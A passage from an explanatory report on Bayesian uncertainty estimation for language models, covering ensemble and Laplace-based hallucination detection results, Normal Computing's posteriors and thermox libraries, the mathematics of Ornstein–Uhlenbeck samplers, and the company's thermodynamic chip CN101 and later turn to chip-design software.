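The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is the best detector in the table. With 100 statements per language, each of the ensemble's two AUROC figures has a sampling error of about 0.02, so its lead over SGD is much more certain than the gap between 0.90 and 0.95. The losses confirm that the Samoan text was very unfamiliar. The original model's loss is only slightly below 11.8, the loss from guessing uniformly over Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

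The ensemble was somewhat worse than SGD at predicting the English statements themselves. Its loss was 4.40, compared with 4.20 for SGD, which means it typically gave the right word about 18% less probability. The SGD result varied by 0.14 between seeds, so chance may explain part of the gap. Averaging the members' predictions can't raise the loss above the members' average loss, so that average must have been at least 4.40.

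The single chain's epistemic score of 0.17 is more worrying. It is far below chance, meaning the chain usually looked less certain about English than about Samoan. Duffield and colleagues suspect that the chain stayed at one peak of the posterior and collected nearly identical parameter settings, whose agreement looked like confidence. That would explain low uncertainty scores, but not quite why the scores for English were higher. On film reviews, the same kind of chain had worked almost as well as the parallel version. A developer who switched from parallel chains to a single chain to save money could therefore get uncertainty scores that rank inputs in the wrong order, and would notice only by testing them on known examples.

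The table doesn't include an ordinary deep ensemble, which here would be ten copies trained with SGD from different seeds. Those copies would also disagree about Samoan, perhaps just as much. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the SGHMC noise and how much from averaging ten models. Averaging probably accounts for most of it, because the noise is so small on large datasets.

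### From unfamiliar text to false statements

On their poster, Duffield and colleagues called epistemic uncertainty "a better indicator of hallucinations", because harmless variation in wording counts as aleatoric uncertainty. They presented the Samoan test as evidence. A simple language-identification program could probably recognise Samoan too, and recognising a foreign language is much easier than recognising a false statement. Most hallucinations that trouble users are fluent answers to ordinary questions in a familiar language.

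The argument about wording also has a gap, because subtracting the aleatoric part removes real uncertainty as well. For example, every member of an ensemble may give the same two answers equal probability, and whichever answer the model then picks has a good chance of being wrong.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) provide a direct test in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They trained five sets of LoRA corrections for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, with different settings and resampled data. They then measured how well various scores detect the model's wrong answers and corrupted input, in which they had swapped the passage or the question for another. The table gives the AUROC for CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, and for TriviaQA without a passage.

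| Score | CoQA, wrong answers | CoQA, corrupted input | TriviaQA, wrong answers | TriviaQA, corrupted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the original model | 0.786 | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| Semantic entropy, 16 sampled answers | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.723 | 0.556 |
| Diagonal Laplace on one set of corrections | 0.822 | 0.828 | 0.789 | 0.601 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.806 | 0.830 | 0.777 | 0.693 |
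| Ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.723 | 0.854 | 0.706 | 0.699 |

Semantic entropy is the usual way to measure uncertainty by sampling several answers. The software groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups, so different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement.

Epistemic uncertainty was better than total uncertainty at detecting corrupted input on four of the five datasets, though only very slightly on two of them, and worse at detecting wrong answers on all five. On CoQA and TriviaQA, it was no better at detecting wrong answers than the entropy of the original model, which needs no ensemble. That comparison is inexact because the original model gave its own answers and so made different mistakes. The overall pattern still fits the Llama 3 experiment well, with disagreement between parameter settings being a good sign of unusual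 input but only a mediocre sign of error.

Accounting for parameter uncertainty still helped, since both the Laplace approximation and the ensemble's total uncertainty scored higher than the original model's entropy on these two datasets. Manchingal and colleagues designed the rule that scored best, with 0.844 on CoQA and 0.833 on TriviaQA. It uses the lowest probability that any ensemble member gives to the chosen answer. This probability falls when the members disagree and also when they all give the answer a low probability, so it keeps the information that the subtraction discards.

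Long answers are harder to test, and most work on Bayesian language models has used multiple-choice questions. *TokUR* (2025) tries mathematical reasoning instead. The software adds random noise to some of a trained model's weights, measures the uncertainty at every token and adds up the results. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, total and aleatoric uncertainty each separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.806, and epistemic uncertainty reached 0.797. Semantic entropy, which was designed for short answers, scored 0.473, slightly below chance.

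These are good results for uncertainty in general, but they don't show that the Bayesian split helps. The noise in *TokUR* has the same strength in every direction it covers, whatever the training data, so it is a very rough approximation of a posterior. Because the score is a sum over tokens, longer solutions also tend to score higher. Models may write longer solutions to problems that are hard for them, which could explain part of the success.

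Sampling several answers from one model is the obvious alternative because it needs no extra training. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out a serious weakness: if five samples all contain the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, among answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement between samples distinguished right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer, which takes a single run, did better at 0.686 and 0.732.

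Parameter uncertainty could in principle help most with confident, repeated errors, but only if the members of the ensemble differ enough to disagree about the answer. The ten Llama 3 models share more than 97% of their parameters, including all those in the first 31 layers. If a falsehood is stored there, all ten may well repeat it.

More varied ensembles would take more compute, although approximations that need less are improving. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a method that takes about 1.23 times the training time of ordinary LoRA and almost no extra memory, compared with 4.19 times the training time for an older form of VI. With that overhead, a developer could reasonably add parameter uncertainty to a model's plain entropy, then test on known errors whether it catches any that entropy misses.

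## May 2024 to 2026: thermox, the hardware plan and the users of the software

On 30 May 2024, six weeks after the launch of posteriors, Normal Computing released thermox, a small Python library that simulates the kind of hardware the company hopes to build, a thermodynamic computer. Such a computer works by letting a noisy physical system settle and measuring its state. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026), Patrick Coles, the company's chief scientist, gives the reason for wanting one, which is that ordinary chips use energy to suppress electrical noise, and programs that need randomness then use more energy to generate it. The samplers in posteriors are programs of this kind. A device whose noise had the right statistics could in principle avoid both uses of energy.

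### How a noisy device solves equations

The simplest motion of this kind is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (OU) process, random motion that is pulled back towards a resting point. One form of it is

dx = −(Ax − b)dt + noise

Here x is a list of d numbers, such as the voltages in a circuit, A is a d × d matrix and b is another list of d numbers. The pull is zero where Ax = b. If A is symmetric and positive definite, the system's energy is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point there, so x always drifts back. The noise keeps x moving around that point, and the average of many measurements approaches the solution of Ax = b.

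For example, the equation Ax = b with A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and b = [3, 3] has the solution x = [1, 1]. If the noise has covariance 2I per unit time (I is the identity matrix), the measurements settle into a bell curve with centre [1, 1] and covariance A⁻¹, the inverse of A. Each coordinate has a variance of 2/3, so the average of 1,000 independent measurements has a standard error of √(0.667/1,000), or about 0.026 per coordinate. The device therefore gives an answer such as 1.02 or 0.98 for each coordinate, and ten times the accuracy would take 100,000 measurements. The scatter of the measurements also gives an estimate of A⁻¹.

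Measurements taken close together are not independent, because x has little time to move between them. The table shows the standard error for 1,000 measurements taken after the system in this example has settled.

| Time between measurements | Total time | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Long enough for independence | – | 0.026 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 |

With frequent measurements, the accuracy depends on how long the device runs, not on how often it is read. *Analysis of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process for Linear Systems*, on the website of a company researcher, proves that, in general, the running time needed grows in proportion to d and to one over the square of the permitted error. Solving the equations directly on an ordinary computer takes time that grows with d³, so a large enough device could be faster, at least when a rough answer is enough.

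*Thermodynamic Linear Algebra* (2023), the company's founding paper on the method, derives its speed-ups for an ideal device that can switch A and b to new values instantly and represent them with arbitrary accuracy. A real circuit can do neither. A matrix for 10,000 variables has 100 million entries, which take time to load.

### What thermox does

Most programs that simulate such a process take many small, noisy steps, as SGLD does. Every step is slightly wrong because the pull changes before the step ends. In the example above, a simulation with steps of 0.1 settles at a variance about 8% too large, and one with steps longer than 0.67 grows without bound.

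For an OU process there is no need for small steps, because mathematicians have long had an exact formula for it. If x is at some point now, its position after a time s follows a bell curve with

mean = m + e^(−As) (x − m)

covariance = A⁻¹ (I − e^(−2As))

where m is the resting point and the noise again has covariance 2I. Starting from [0, 0] in the example, the exact mean after one unit of time is 0.950 in each coordinate. Ten steps of 0.1 give 0.972.

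To use the formula, thermox first diagonalises the matrix, which means finding directions in which the motion splits into separate one-dimensional problems. In the example, these directions are the sum of the two coordinates, with a pull of strength 3, and their difference, with a pull of strength 1. Diagonalising takes about d³ operations and each sample afterwards takes about d², so N samples take about d³ + Nd². A simulator with small steps takes about d² operations for every step. For 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, with 100 steps between samples, the simulator needs about a billion operations, while thermox needs about 11 million.

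In the launch post, *thermox*, Duffield and Donatella (2024) compared the library with diffrax, a popular JAX package for differential equations, and reported that thermox was up to 800 times faster at d = 100. That result was for a large number of time steps, the case that suits thermox best. Diffrax is also more general, since it can simulate processes with any kind of pull, while thermox can simulate only those whose pull is linear. For OU processes, thermox does have a speed advantage, and it has no time-step error.

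The launch post is less reliable as a guide to the mathematics. Its formula for the process has a resting point of b, but its formula for the mean settles at A⁻¹b, and at time zero that second formula doesn't return the starting point. Duffield, Donatella and Melanson (2024), in *thermox*, the package's documentation, define the process as

dx = −A(x − b)dt + noise

A user who passes A and b from the example to `thermox.sample` will therefore get samples around [3, 3] rather than [1, 1]. To get samples around [1, 1], the user has to pass [1, 1] as the resting point, which means solving the equations first.

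The library also has a function, `thermox.linalg.solve`, that approximates the solution of Ax = b by averaging samples from a simulated device. It is impractical for real use because the d³ preparation alone takes at least as much computation as solving the system directly, and a direct solution is accurate to many digits. In 100 dimensions, a standard solver needs roughly a third of a million operations, while thermox with 1,000 samples needs the 11 million above and leaves a random error.

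The purpose of thermox is to show how a device would behave before anyone builds it. Duffield and Donatella add that it sets a baseline, because any experiment meant to show an advantage for thermodynamic hardware would have to beat it, much as quantum computers have to beat simulations on ordinary machines. That is a sensible test for a device that produces OU samples, but it is too easy for one that solves equations. The customer then needs only the solution, not the random path to it, so the hardware has to beat the standard solver.

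### From simulated hardware to Bayesian models

In the launch post, Duffield and Donatella describe how thermox and posteriors could work together. A Laplace approximation from posteriors has a centre θ* and a precision matrix Λ, the inverse of its covariance. If a user enters Λ as A and θ* as the resting point, thermox produces the samples that an ideal thermodynamic device would draw from that approximation. The user can then see how the device's settling time and the correlation between its samples would affect the model's predictions. In the long term, the company wanted to replace thermox with a real device.

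How much such a device would help depends on the matrix. With a diagonal approximation, the parameters are independent, so an ordinary computer can sample each one with a single random number. A device would help more with a dense matrix, but memory limits those to perhaps tens of thousands of parameters. In both cases, the Laplace approximation must be computed before sampling starts, and the network still has to run once for every sample, usually on ordinary chips.

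*Thermodynamic Bayesian Inference* (Aifer, Duffield and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which the circuit samples from the posterior directly, without the Laplace approximation. The circuit's energy at each setting is proportional to the negative logarithm of the posterior. In contact with heat, the circuit spends most of its time at low energies, and the time it spends at each setting is proportional to that setting's posterior probability.

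A case with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1, and someone takes one reading of 4 with an error variance of 1. The prior pulls θ towards 0 with strength θ, and the reading pulls it towards 4 with strength θ − 4. Together they give

dθ = −(2θ − 4)dt + noise

This is an OU process that settles into a distribution with mean 2 and variance 1/2, which is the correct posterior. In the proposed circuit, one network of resistors represents the prior and another represents the data. The currents through the inductors that join the two networks represent the parameters.

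Aifer and colleagues calculate that, for bell-curve problems like this one, the wait for a sample grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so doubling the number adds about 0.7 time constants. The energy grows slightly faster than the number of parameters. They warn that comparing times alone can make an analogue device look better than it is, because the device grows with the problem. In their design, every pair of parameters can need its own coupling resistor, so a network for 10,000 parameters would have up to 50 million resistors.

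They tested the designs only in simulation. A standard circuit simulator reproduced the right posterior for two parameters. For larger bell-curve problems they used thermox, and the samples approached the posterior at the predicted rate. The second circuit was for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose posterior is not a bell curve. With an extra assumption, the theory again predicted that the time needed would grow logarithmically with the number of parameters, but in simulation it grew roughly in proportion to that number. The simulations may have been too small to show the long-run trend. Errors from the time steps may also have distorted the result, because thermox requires a linear pull and could not be used here. In the abstract of a workshop version, Aifer, Donatella and colleagues (2024) limited their speed claim to the bell-curve case.

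Ordinary computers already handle that case well. A neural network's posterior is much more irregular than a logistic regression's, and neither circuit can represent it.

### CN101

The company's first working device was a circuit board with eight coupled analogue cells. Its first chip, CN101, followed in 2025. Normal Computing's *Normal ASICs* dates the tape-out, when engineers finalise a design for manufacturing, to June, while Coles dates it to July. The team ran the first successful test in August, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA, a British government agency that funds risky research, has supported the project since October 2024.

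Unlike the circuits of 2024, CN101 is a digital chip made with standard manufacturing processes. It imitates random motion with a lattice random walk, a series of small up-or-down moves that also underlies the SGLRW sampler in posteriors. AI Engineer's *AI for semiconductor design and thermodynamic computing* describes the chip's answers as averages of this motion over time, as in the equation-solving example. When Normal Computing announced CN101, it named Bayesian inference among the calculations the chip would accelerate.

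The results that Coles reported in August 2026 are mostly about images. One chip generated handwritten digits, and six chips together generated small colour pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. The pictures matched those from ordinary arithmetic with a pixel error of about 0.06. The chips also needed 62 times fewer cycles when they ran all the layers of the calculation together than when they ran them one after another. This compares two ways of using CN101, so it is little evidence of whether the chip beats a graphics processor. Coles gives no measurement of energy use. The company's thousandfold energy saving is a target for later chips, and ARIA notes that nobody yet knows how far the approach can scale or at what point noise starts to spoil the results.

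Apparently, posteriors has never run on thermodynamic hardware. Coles lists Bayesian neural networks among the company's target workloads but doesn't mention the library or a test. The library's closest connection to the hardware is SGLRW, which brings the chip's style of random motion into the software. Running posteriors on the hardware would take further work, because the library relies on PyTorch to calculate the gradients of an arbitrary network.

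The hardware has also moved away from what thermox simulates. The equation solver and the Bayesian circuits both need a system to settle into equilibrium. Coles writes that the company now prefers devices that stay out of equilibrium and finish at a set time, with the system's path as the calculation. Thermox can simulate such a path only if the pull on the system is linear, but an image generator is a neural network, so its pull is nonlinear.

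### Who uses the two libraries

Public interest in posteriors has been modest. In mid-2024 the library had 270 stars (given by users who like a project) and 11 forks (users' copies, often made to modify the code) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. By May 2025 Normal Computing's GitHub page listed 355 stars and 17 forks for posteriors, and 43 stars and 8 forks for thermox. Most of the stars for posteriors therefore date from its first few months. The company's most popular project on that page was Fuji-Web, an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, with 429 stars.

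Stars measure attention rather than use. Published work is better evidence of use, and most of it comes from the company. Aifer and colleagues used thermox for their Bayesian simulations. Normal Computing's *Update examples readmes and add citation* describes code in thermox that repeats the simulations in another company paper, on matrix exponentials. Donatella writes on the page *Open-source contributions* that the company uses thermox internally to simulate its hardware. Company staff also helped run the SGLRW experiments in posteriors.

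Aifer and colleagues cite the posteriors paper as one of several general references on Bayesian prediction, but they use thermox for their experiments with Gaussian models. Counting such citations as use of the library would make it look more established than it is.

No company is publicly known to use either library, and no well-known paper by researchers unconnected with Normal Computing relies on one. Even people interested in the hardware can manage without thermox. For example, marimo's public notebook *thermodynamic linear algebra* lets readers watch a simulated device invert a 2 × 2 matrix. The notebook runs its own loop of small time steps, discards the first 5,000 and estimates the inverse from the rest. For a matrix this small, the loop takes only a few lines of code, and the exactness of thermox would add little.

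Donatella's page calls posteriors the "go-to library" for measuring uncertainty in language models. Public evidence does not support this, though a library for such a specialised task was unlikely to match the millions of downloads of Outlines, and private use would leave few traces.

Both libraries remain available under an open-source licence that allows commercial use, and the company has not abandoned them. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, verified version 0.0.6 of thermox on 20 October 2026, and SGLRW was recently added to posteriors. Development seems to depend heavily on Duffield, the first author of both libraries. His projects on PyPI also include cuthbert, a newer library for state-space models, which track a hidden quantity as it changes over time.

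### The turn towards chips

The company's priorities changed soon after these releases. In late 2023 its researchers were writing about memory, planning and explanation in language models, and Normal Computing's posts continued on similar subjects up to posteriors and Fuji-Web in spring 2024. From October 2024 to September 2025 the posts were almost entirely about chips: funding from ARIA, a $35 million announcement in March 2025 about AI for the semiconductor industry, and then CN101.

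The company's commercial product is now Normal EDA (electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips). Normal Computing's *Normal EDA* describes a system that reads a chip's specification and generates test plans and other material for checking the design. Mistakes are expensive, as a modern AI chip can cost more than $500 million to develop. In March 2026 the company raised another $50 million in a round led by Samsung's investment fund, mainly to expand this business. Sbahi told Goldman that more than half of the ten largest semiconductor companies by revenue already used the software. Normal EDA is a separate product from posteriors, which has no known commercial success close to this.

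The reliability argument of 2023 still partly applies, since chip makers also need to know when an AI system has made a mistake, but the main method is different. In April 2026 the company and Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, published DRAMBench, which tests how well AI systems turn written specifications for memory chips into formal models. Engineers can check a design against a formal model, whereas an uncertainty score only indicates that something may be wrong.

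Normal Computing's hardware plans have widened from image generation to include language models. Coles says the current focus is running language models with less energy by doing the heaviest calculations inside the memory, and the company now advertises accelerator cards for ordinary servers. The 2025 announcement of CN101 scheduled video generation for late 2027 or early 2028, but the later roadmap on *Normal ASICs* delays it to 2029.

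Normal Computing still describes uncertainty quantification as one of its research areas. In 2026, its research page, *Bridging AI with the physical world*, leads with DRAMBench and still lists the launch post for thermox below it. The page mentions posteriors in a single sentence about open-source work, alongside Outlines.
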